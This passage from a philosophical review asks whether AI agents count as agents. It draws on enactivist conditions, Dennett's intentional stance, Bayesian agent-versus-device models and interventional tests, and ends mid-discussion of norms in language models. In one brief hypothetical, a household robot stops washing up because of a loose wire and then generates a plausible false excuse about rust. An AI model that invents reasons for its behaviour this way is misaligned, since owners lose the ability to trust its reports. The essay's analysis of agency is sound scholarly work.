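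- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the one that adjusts how it and its surroundings affect each other, at least some of the time.
- Normativity: it makes these adjustments according to norms that its own organisation generates, so it can succeed or fail by them.

A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in the same way, the observer's own boundary would require another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary, the membrane.

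Asymmetry is harder to define. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it simply mean dominating the interaction, because someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues write the relation as

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p belongs to Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between system and environment. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions, p, for a limited time. The diver, for example, replaces standing on firm ground with free fall by pushing off from the rock. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeller can often choose whether to count something as a condition or an ordinary variable,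 so the result of this test still depends partly on the observer.

The tremors of Parkinson's disease show why an agent also needs norms. They come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because no norm applies to them. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close for warmth, the movement meets the kitten's needs, but it isn't the kitten's action because the mother does the moving. The bacterium meets all three conditions, since it makes itself, adjusts its own swimming, and will starve if it gets this wrong.

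Barandiaran and colleagues call such a system autonomous, which here means self-maintaining. This is more than operational autonomy but less than what most philosophers mean by self-governance, since a bacterium maintains itself without ever considering its goals. They also say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes that sustain one another could be habits or patterns of brain activity. But they exclude a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside. Such a machine could still score well on several of Dung's dimensions.

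### Language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They find that language models do not meet the individuality condition, since people build them and keep them running. Once training is over, answering a question does not change the model. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

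Language models also fail the normativity requirement, because they have no existence to maintain and people chose the measure of error that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the text produced by models has a purposeful structure, since models learn from writing full of human purposes. They add that a model can find mistakes in its output when asked, but never does so unprompted. This evidence is now out of date, since an AI agent can run a test, detect a failure and change its plan without being prompted. But the agent is still working to the developer's standard, so the stronger reason, that people chose the norm, still holds.

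Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Engineers strengthen this loop by adding stored memory, planning, self-review and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control over his life with notes and photographs. Their judgement of "partly" now looks like a minimum, because an AI agent that has spent a day changing files is responding mostly to a situation it produced.

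They conclude that a language model is an automaton, a "library-that-talks", and not an agent. Better performance alone wouldn't change this conclusion, because a model could do every task perfectly without producing itself or having anything to lose.

### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger goes further and argues that no algorithm running on a digital computer could be an agent, even inside a robot. Besides self-production, he relies on two differences between computers and organisms. First, engineers separate software from hardware so that the same computer can run any program, while in a cell the two are inseparable, because the cell needs enzymes to read its genes and makes those enzymes by reading its genes. Second, an algorithm operates in a "small world" in which its code and data define every problem in advance. An organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often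 misleading, and it must work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem.

Of Jaeger's claims, the one about small worlds has held up least well. Recent results in mathematics don't count against it, because he expected algorithms to beat people at long proofs. But he wrote that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings, and Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his conclusion about agency, report that language models can explain jokes. And when a developer asks an AI agent to fix a slow program, nobody has defined "slow" or listed what might be relevant. Jaeger could reply that the definitions are implicit in the training data, but then it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count against his claim.

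His point about persistence is better. An algorithm spends no energy on staying in existence, and people can store, erase and reload it without impairing how it works. But laboratories also freeze bacteria for years and thaw them when needed, so being storable doesn't by itself show that a thing has nothing at stake. A thawed bacterium must start maintaining itself again or die, whereas a restarted AI agent doesn't have to maintain itself, because a power company and a team of technicians keep it running.

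Some biologists agree with Jaeger. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, doubt that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and attribute any apparent agency in machines to the people who made them. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose calling AI that gives an impression of agency "agentic" and reserving "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which arguably only organisms do at present.

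### Are the objectives of AI agents pre-programmed?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic agency from full autonomy and argue that current AI has neither. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment. It doesn't require consciousness, and a bacterium has it. They say AI systems lack it because these systems work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and can't adapt to new contexts.

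If "pre-programmed" means that somebody wrote the objective into the system beforehand, it poorly describes an AI agent in 2026, which typically receives its task in ordinary language after training. Developers don't write out all its standards of conduct either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) contrasts language models with older systems of interacting programs, whose builders designed how each program handled norms. With language models, as with animals, researchers may not know what mechanisms are involved.

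The word fits even less well if it means that the system follows a fixed routine, since nobody could have scripted Claude's long run on Fermat's Last Theorem line by line.

The remaining claim is that the objective came from outside, as it did when an Anthropic researcher chose the theorem. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the source of the criteria it uses. A reinforcement learning program has this ability, since it learns from rewards whether its behaviour turned out well over time, but people define the rewards. Similarly, some developers have a language model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written "constitution", but people write the principles.

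Rafiee and Sutton deny that language models can evaluate their own output without outside signals. This seems to conflict with the existence of AI agents that check their work as they go, though those checks often do depend on outside signals such as test results. Rafiee and Sutton also think, more plausibly, that even methods that reward a program for curiosity fall short of norms arising from the system's own organisation.

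But, as with Popa's argument about designers' goals, a goal that comes from outside doesn't rule out basic agency, since the bacterium didn't choose its goal either. An enactivist can answer that the goal is still the bacterium's own because the bacterium dies if it fails, while Claude would have lost nothing by failing to prove the theorem. This is a better argument, but it depends on what is at stake for the system and no longer on whether anyone programmed its objectives.

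Formosa and colleagues have a stronger case against full autonomy. They argue that an autonomous person needs values that are authentically her own, skills such as reflecting on those values and changing them, and worthwhile options. To illustrate the need for options, they borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. An AI agent can criticise its developers' principles in words, but if the developers disagree, they can retrain it, and it has no comparable way to make its own revision last.

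### Could something else be at stake?

Haugeland also thought that an agent must have something at stake, but he meant commitment to the standards of a practice, not survival. A woman who drowns while rescuing a stranger's child has still acted, which gives some reason to separate such commitment from survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits to relatives and other members of the species, but this doesn't explain what made the rescue her own action.

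Barandiaran and Almendros can give a better explanation, because they think people maintain both a body and an identity made of habits. A philosopher who struggles over a paper is maintaining her identity as a philosopher, and the drowned woman may have been acting as the kind of person she was. If so, metabolism is only one way to have something at stake, and we have to ask whether a machine could have another.

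A robotic vacuum cleaner doesn't count as autonomous just because it returns to its dock when its battery runs low. It follows a rule set by an engineer, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat a fixed rule of that kind as an outside constraint. An AI agent that keeps notes on how it works, and rewrites them after each task, comes a little closer, because its activity shapes what it does later. But the notes would survive if the agent never ran again, while a habit fades without practice. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. A robot that lost its skills unless it used them, and sought out chances to use them, would be a serious candidate for autonomy.

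Enactivists disagree about whether autonomy requires anything like biological metabolism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes "soft" positions that accept artificial self-maintenance instead. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) specifies that engineers would have to combine a body, participation in language and a precarious existence in one continuing system. It classifies AI assistants that persist over time as having only the language, and robots and simulated creatures that regulate their own internal state as having only the body and the precariousness.

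### Life or agency?

Another objection is that the three conditions describe being alive, which is different from being an agent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher and biologist James DiFrisco says agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour. He thinks extending it to all organisms risks crediting them with a hidden self-awareness. In *Biological agency*, he and Gawne also argue against the claim that neither an organism's mechanisms nor natural selection can explain its agency. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such a claim would need strong proof, but thinks they aim their criticism too broadly. Barandiaran and colleagues don't make that claim, since they are trying to say what kind of mechanism produces agency.

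In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) separate autonomy from agency while keeping a biological approach. They define autonomy as the continual rebuilding of the structures that keep a system going. Agency also requires the system to anticipate possible futures and adjust its dealings with the environment accordingly, so something can be autonomous without being an agent. They group Barandiaran and colleagues with theorists who equate agency with keeping oneself stable, and object that a flame or a thermostat would then count as an agent. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, since a thermostat doesn't produce itself and somebody else chose its setting. But the distinction between autonomy and agency is useful, because an AI agent anticipates a great deal but maintains none of the structures that keep it running, and a theory that treats the two abilities as one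 will describe it badly.

DiFrisco's objection is partly about how to use a word, and the enactivists can stop applying the word to bacteria without losing their main point. They would still have identified something that a bacterium has and an AI agent lacks, but they would need a separate argument that nothing can act without it. Their strongest argument is that a goal means nothing to a system that can't be better or worse off.

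### Groups, and people with machines

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, applies the conditions to a person who works so closely with a device that each continually affects the other. In her view, the pair forms a single system that sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something it values. She argues that since this system as a whole isn't alive, an agent needn't be alive. But she grants that the person does everything needed to meet the conditions.

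Tomczyk draws on Fred Cummins, who redraws the boundary in the kitten example. If we treat mother and kitten as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family is an agent. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw the boundary differently for different purposes. This makes the conditions for agency much easier to meet, but it weakens the individuality condition, which Barandiaran and colleagues introduced so that identifying an agent wouldn't depend on an observer.

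Groups raise the same problem. Tomczyk argues that a group can produce its own norms, such as the rule that people in a queue wait their turn. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who are free to leave and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoids this problem by treating acts of communication as the parts of a social system, since each act gives rise to more. Mingers replies that people still have to perform those acts. Tomczyk thinks groups can meet the conditions anyway, but again only through living members.

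Tomczyk's argument therefore offers less support for AI agency than it seems to. The developer and the AI agent might together count as an agent, much as Noller treats AI as an extension of the person who uses it, but the AI agent wouldn't count as one on its own. Tomczyk doesn't rule out an artificial agent in future, but she expects that it would function like a living organism.

### Agency without company

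A bacterium alone in a drop of water meets all three conditions, as do a stray dog and the woman who grew up alone on an island. On this view, minimal agency doesn't require a shared social world or anyone's recognition. Barandiaran and colleagues state that agents don't get their identity from a community of other agents. They add that an agent may still depend on others for its development and evolution, but such dependence is part of how some agents come to exist rather than what makes them agents.

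This does not count against the self-governance version of the social participation condition, because nobody thinks a bacterium reflects on its norms. Formosa and colleagues even give other people a role in self-governance. They hold that full autonomy requires, among other attitudes, seeing oneself as entitled to set and pursue one's own ends "among peers", and it is hard to see how someone who had never met a peer could come to do that.

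## Whether agents are predictable or unpredictable

A biologist who knows that sugar is good for bacteria can predict roughly where one will swim without working out what is happening inside it. On one view, agents are typically predictable in this way, because we can tell what they will do from their goals. But if the biologist worked out the chemistry and could calculate every turn in advance, many people would be less inclined to call the bacterium an agent, because it would look like a mechanism.

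Predictability seems to be evidence both for and against agency. Much of this conflict disappears if we ask who is predicting and how. People can predict a system from its mechanism, its past habits or its goals, and a system can be easy to predict in one of these ways and almost impossible to predict in another.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict without opening an alarm clock that it will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

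Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle use any of the three stances. Tracking the electric currents would take far longer than the game. A programmer who had read the code might predict that the computer would stop searching after three minutes. An opponent who knows nothing about computers can see that the computer's queen is under attack and expect the computer to move or defend it. The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the machine, but its predictions fail if the program plays badly.

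Describing a system by its goals isn't always the best way to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third example is a computer that plays games, such as the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

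### Does successful prediction make something an agent?

Dennett linked agency to predictability, at least in one well-known statement of his theory. He wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Christian List (2025) in *Can AI systems have free will?* Dung's test for whether a system has a goal follows the same idea.

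List thinks this makes agency too much a matter of interpretation. He treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but they don't think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

Suppose a hidden operator steers a robot through a maze. Visitors who assume that the robot wants to get out will predict its movements very well. On Dennett's definition, the robot seems to be an intentional system. On List's reading, the visitors have good but misleading evidence that it is an agent. Dennett could reply that the robot isn't voluminously predictable, because the visitors' predictions would fail as soon as the operator stopped steering. This reply is reasonable, but it makes agency depend on what would happen in other circumstances, which is more a fact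 about the robot than about the people watching it.

List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are and states that represent how they should be. For the agent to control its actions, these states must also make the difference to what it does. If List raised his arm to vote yes, for example, it must be true that his arm would have stayed down had he not intended to vote that way, and that it would still have gone up had he intended it in slightly different circumstances. Whether an AI system has such states is largely an empirical question. List cites a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that encode where places are and when things happened. This is some evidence that the models represent how things are, but a map also encodes where places are, and it has no states that represent how things should be.

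Neither version makes agency a status that a community grants. The woman who grew up alone on an island would be predictable from her need for water even if nobody ever tried to predict what she would do.

### Arguments for unpredictability

One argument that agents must be hard to predict comes from Dennett's own later work on free will, at least as Hooker (2018) reads it in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. On this reading, we credit people with freedom because human behaviour has become too complex to explain except as free choice. Hooker says this implies that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanistically. He rejects that conclusion, but it has some appeal, since nobody needs to mention a light switch's goals when its wiring explains everything it does.

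The idea is compatible with the intentional stance. A Go program can be too complex for anyone to predict from its parameters and still be easy to predict in outline from its goal. The goal is so useful for prediction because the program is so complex.

A more radical view is that agency is only the observer's failure to explain and predict. A person whose word processor keeps moving her pictures may feel that it is working against her, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. A computer game's characters seem less alive once a player has learned their routines. On this view, a being that could predict us completely would find no agents among us, without overlooking anything.

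Random devices are a counterexample to the idea that unpredictability makes something an agent, since nobody can predict a fair die and nobody thinks it is choosing. A defender can reply that we know the odds for dice, and that things look like agents only when we can't even give odds. But an intermittent rattle in a car can baffle its owner in this way, and she doesn't conclude that the car is rattling on purpose. Psychologists have tested whether unpredictable machines seem more like agents, but even if they do, that wouldn't make them agents, because how unpredictable a machine seems depends on what the observer knows.

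The view does draw on a real observation, which tennis can illustrate. A player who always serves to the same corner, even though he is losing points, may seem to be playing like a machine. Another player serves to her opponent's weaker side, but switches whenever the opponent moves across to cover it. Anyone who understands tennis can predict her too, but she doesn't seem mechanical. The first player looks mechanical because his habit persists when it no longer serves his goal.

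### Why a predictable system can still be an agent

List dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict this because they know his preferences. He still has a choice when the waiter comes, and he makes it for a reason his friends understand. List concludes that free will, which he thinks requires more than agency, doesn't require unpredictability.

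Hooker reaches a similar conclusion about a machine. He imagines a household robot whose owner knows its programming so well that, given enough time and computing power, she could deduce everything it will do. One day it does not wash the dishes. When she asks why, it says its joints are starting to rust, its mechanic told it to stay away from water, and it is waiting for a rustproof coating. If she can regularly deal with the robot in this way, Hooker says, she can rationally regard it as an agent. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by natural causes and by reasons the agent could give. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups can be explained in both ways, but a hiccup or a mosquito's bite has only natural causes, so Hooker would also exclude the bacterium.

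His requirement would be too easy to meet if a robot only had to produce a plausible story. A robot could stop washing up because of a loose wire and then generate the excuse about rust. The owner can test this excuse by having the joints coated against rust. If the robot still refuses to wash up, rust was probably not the reason.

Hooker adds that reasons explain an action only if they are consistent with everyone else acting on them. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient can't consistently want everyone to do so, since nobody would then believe the lies. He infers that truly autonomous machines would be ethical. The published version, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim 2019), contrasts this view with the common picture of an autonomous agent as one that sets its own agenda free of any constraint. But Hooker's argument has the awkward consequence that a confidence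 trickster who lies for convenience isn't acting at all. We can accept his point about the robot without accepting this consequence.

The idea that agents need an open future also links agency to unpredictability. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that Steward extends this requirement even to the simplest animals that she counts as agents. But determinism is different from predictability. Determinism means that the present state of the world fixes what happens next, whether or not anyone could calculate it. The weather might be fully determined even if nobody could forecast it reliably. And even if the decay of each radioactive atom is undetermined, physicists can predict very accurately how fast a lump of radium will decay.

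List thinks agents need alternative possibilities, but only at the level at which we describe their choices. Even if the exact state of every circuit in a computer allows only one next step, several actions may be possible given only what the system believes and wants. One objection is that leaving out details doesn't create real options, since a tossed coin can also land either way if we ignore exactly how someone tossed it. List can reply that his other conditions exclude the coin, because it has no beliefs or desires that control how it lands. This is a good answer about the coin, but it won't satisfy someone like Steward, who thinks agency requires the future itself to be open.

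### One system and three predictors

Suppose once more that a developer asks an AI agent in the morning to make a slow program faster. An engineer with a copy of the model, the same inputs and the same random numbers could in principle predict every word it will write, but she would have to do as much computing as the agent itself. A colleague who has used the system for a month expects it to run the tests before changing anything, though an update could change that habit. The developer, who knows only what she asked for, can't say which files it will edit, but she expects the program to be faster by evening.

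All three are predicting the same system on the same day. Neither the developer's ignorance of the details nor the engineer's copy determines whether it is an agent. When a system is good at finding means to an end, we can often predict the end better than the means, which is why the passenger in a driverless taxi can be certain of the destination but surprised by the route.

Prediction may interfere with choice in one case. Hooker imagines watching a brain scanner's readout that indicates when he is about to move his finger. He might then be unable to choose freely whether to move it, because knowing the answer disrupts his deliberation. This problem arises only when people see predictions of their own actions, so a friend who saw the readout in another room wouldn't interfere with Hooker's choice.

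Complexity matters in List's theory as a reason to use the intentional stance. He doesn't attribute free will to chess computers or thermostats, because we can explain them without mentioning choice. If an AI system were so complex that only explanations in terms of goals were feasible, he would treat it as he treats people. What is feasible depends on who is explaining, so someone with a better computer might not need to mention the system's goals. On List's reading, that person would have lost one reason for thinking that the system is an agent, but the system wouldn't have changed.

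### Comparing agent models with device models

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison of explanations into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. If an observer starts with even odds, then after watching some behaviour,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

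where A is the probability that the agent models together gave to that behaviour and D is the probability that the device models gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. Each device model had a table that gave a move for each of the 24 combinations of these, with some chance of error. In the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, again with some chance of error.

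When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device models easily outperformed the agent models. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models did better by a factor of about 900. They also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it needed only 36, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device was unlikely to get there.

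In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device models predicted this much better than agent models that assumed a fixed goal, but less well than agent models that allowed the goal to change. So whether a system is classed as an agent depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer has considered.

A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps scored 0.92 as a device and 0.08 as an agent. This fits the point that randomness isn't agency, but the 0.92 means only that the device models explained the moves better than the agent models did, and both predicted them badly. A model that gave each of the four directions a probability of a quarter would have done about 20 times better than the device models.

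The calculation also depends on how much computing the observer can do. In one version, every extra bit in a model's description halves its starting weight, which favours short descriptions. An observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device by adding one general program that works out what agents do, so the agent description could be shorter by at most the fixed length of that program. If the observer also has to take into account how much computing each description requires, the agent description's advantage can be much larger. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on who is predicting, and call the probability subjective.

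*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method was tested only in small grids. Applying it to an AI agent that works with thousands of files would require a much longer list of possible goals and devices.

### Moving the goal

An example with invented numbers shows what this kind of comparison can establish. A small robot stands on a tiled floor, ten tiles west of its charging dock. It can move in four directions, and it moves east ten times. A goal model, on which the robot wants to reach the dock, gave each of these moves a probability of 0.9. A random model gave each of them 0.25. The ratio between the two is

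(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000.

The goal model is therefore about 366,000 times better than the random model at predicting what the robot did. But nobody seriously thought the robot was moving at random. A habit model, in which the robot just tends to go east, also gave each move a probability of 0.9. The ratio between the goal and habit models is exactly 1, so the ten moves give us no reason to prefer either, and neither would another thousand moves east from the same place.

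To tell the two models apart, we put the robot back at the start, move the dock to the west, and make sure the robot can detect the change. The goal model now gives a move west a probability of 0.9. The habit model still gives 0.9 to a move east and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions, so a move west gets about 0.033. Each move west therefore favours the goal model by 27 to 1, and three favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. If the robot goes east again, the same odds favour the habit model.

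A sceptic can propose a better habit, such as steering towards the dock's light, which predicts the move west as well as the goal model does. We then rewire the wheels so that the command for east sends the robot west. A robot that only steers towards the light will keep driving away from the dock, but one that wants to reach the dock and can learn from what happens will start using the opposite command. The sceptic can then add a rule for crossed wires, and another for the next change. No single experiment will stop this, but the list of rules keeps growing, while the explanation that the robot wants to reach the dock needs no additions.

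### What the system would do if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

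They criticise Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does, because a system like the rock can produce the best possible result by accident. They also point out that when there are very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, the description of each one is so brief that mentioning a goal doesn't make it shorter.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

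0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change either fact. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should choose left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time, it should also choose left, because aiming left is now the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that adapts to both changes is choosing according to where its choice will take it.

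The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, for instance over many trials, or even a very clever mouse would fail. Kenton and colleagues also describe how to distinguish what a system wants from the means it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, while a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep responding.

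Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a new environment and the finished program generally can't.

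That is harder to apply to today's AI agents. Their numerical weights usually stay fixed while they work, but people can tell them in ordinary language that something has changed, and they could also discover it from an error message. If the developer says that the usual test command now deletes files, an AI agent may well find another way to run the tests. Where this happens reliably, the finished system meets the criterion without our having to take its training into account.

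Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, links this approach to Dennett's. He regards two conditions for agency as essentially equivalent: it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals, and the system adapts robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals. The Go network suggests that they aren't equivalent. It is very useful to say that the network wants to win, but only while the rules stay the same. If they changed so that the player with less territory won, a fixed network that had learned only ordinary Go would keep playing for more territory. The word "robustly" also matters for language models. Ward notes that they sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt, which counts against their having a stable goal.

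### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The thermostat is an agent or not according to whether we include its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They take four conditions, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer has to make a separate choice for each:

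- Boundary: a stick may be part of the person who wields it or part of her surroundings.
- Source of action: whether an action starts inside the system depends on which causes the observer puts in the model.
- Goal: we could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, or a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals.
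- Adaptation: a program that responds differently to different inputs is adapting if any change in output counts, but it isn't if only a change in its overall rule counts.

Kenton and colleagues agree that the choice of causes affects the result. If a model of the mouse includes its position but leaves out the cheese, their method will identify the position as what the mouse wants.

These examples show that a judgement about agency is incomplete until we specify the system and the changes that matter. Some answers are still better than others. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but once we choose the track, we can measure the speed. Likewise, once we decide to consider the thermostat without its designers and to reverse the heater, we can test whether it adapts. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they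 suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing one. By that standard, saying that the rock wishes to convince people that it is a rock is a poor explanation, because it predicts nothing that we didn't already know. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of perspective. They look for something inside the system instead, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and because circumstances can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. They divide systems into three classes:

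- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems also respond to past inputs, but always by the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

In the simplest Class III system, the output is R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] plus noise, where I(t) is the input and T(t) is the current rule. The next rule is T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)), so it depends on the old rule and the latest output. Kagan and colleagues propose that only systems in this class can be agents, but not that all of them are. One of their examples of the class is a simulated electrical component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity in response to its recent activity, without learning anything.

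The proposal is useful for ruling systems out, but its results depend on the choice of frame, as do those of Floridi and Sanders's adaptability test. Since G stays fixed, we can count T as part of the system's state, and the system then looks like Class II. Thermostats are also hard to place. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on and off, in Class II. A system whose rule changes can still be predictable to someone who knows G and the inputs.

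### Whose goals, and in whose company?

A system can pass all these tests with a goal that somebody gave it. If the developer tells the AI agent halfway through the day to save memory instead of time, it may drop its plan and make a new one. This is good evidence that a goal explains its behaviour better than a habit does. Formosa and colleagues say that current AI's objectives come from outside and keep it within rigid boundaries. The change of plan counts against the claim about rigid boundaries, but it doesn't affect the claim that the objectives come from outside, and it shows how easily the developer can replace those objectives.

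In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to include the origin of a system's goals in the definition of agency. They describe agency partly as a gap between a system's own dynamics and an observer's model of it. They say explicitly that this gap is more than a failure of prediction, so their view differs from the view that agents are unpredictable. On their account, a bacterium would still be an agent even if we had a perfectly accurate model of it, because it generates the constraints that keep it going. They say language models aren't agents because engineers shape them to satisfy objectives specified from outside.

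One of their examples makes the contrast less clear. When the temperature rises, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration, as if it expected oxygen to run out. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the lineage adapted over many generations, just as the thermostat adapts only if we include its designers. A single bacterium with the old response would keep preparing for a shortage that wasn't coming. Horibe and Suzuki can still say that no engineer chose the bacterium's goals, but neither moving the sugar nor changing the temperature would test that claim about where the goals came from.

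The tests also don't require a social world. The mouse is alone with its cheese, and the robot could find its dock in an empty building. The calculations can include other people, but only as more things that respond to what the system does. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot helping a human who has exactly the same goal. Their method finds the right causal relations but assigns all the decisions to a single agent, because it uses goals to tell agents apart. They present this as a limitation for later work to remove. To find out whether an AI agent takes part in a shared world, researchers would have to change what other people expect of it while keeping its task the same, and see whether it responds.

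## How AI systems behave among people and other AI systems

An AI system that takes part in a social world should be able to respond to changes in what others expect and judge a new case roughly as an insider would. A group of such systems might also settle on customs that nobody gave them. Researchers have looked for all three behaviours in recent experiments. It is harder to observe whether a system stands by what it has said.

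### Responding to norms and owning them

Suppose a language model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. When the user corrects it, it apologises and uses Canberra for the rest of the conversation, but it may make the same mistake in a new one. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses this example to distinguish responding to norms from owning them. The model responds to the norm of correcting one's errors, because it changes its answer when challenged. To own the norm, the model would have to recognise it as binding on itself, treat its answers as commitments, and be answerable for them later. A geography teacher who made this mistake would expect herself to get it right in the next lesson, and so would her pupils.

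Some AI systems can now retrieve their statements from earlier conversations, but Leighton argues that finding an old statement is different from being committed to it. A person who discovers that she said the opposite last month feels some pressure to explain herself or change her mind. Leighton thinks that for a language model, the old statement is only more text that affects its next output.

Researchers could test this by showing a system two conflicting answers it gave in different weeks, asking which it stands by, and checking months later whether it has kept to its choice. A system that passed would have much of what Leighton finds missing, but not all, because Leighton also requires self-awareness, which a record of kept commitments couldn't prove. Leighton describes the gap both as a conceptual one that better training won't close and as a feature of current systems. The claim about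 current systems is easier to defend, since how well a system keeps track of its commitments depends on how people build it. Being answerable also depends on other people, as the view of agency as a licence implies, because someone has to ask the system to account for its mistakes.

### A fringe paper and a goat

According to Collins and Kusch's theory, many actions require an insider's sense of context. One way to test a machine for this is to give it a case that nobody has written about and compare its judgement with that of insiders. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) begins with the insiders' judgement, taken from a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper was written by a physics professor, and one of the group remarked that "this man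 knows how to write a scientific paper", but they chose not to follow it up.

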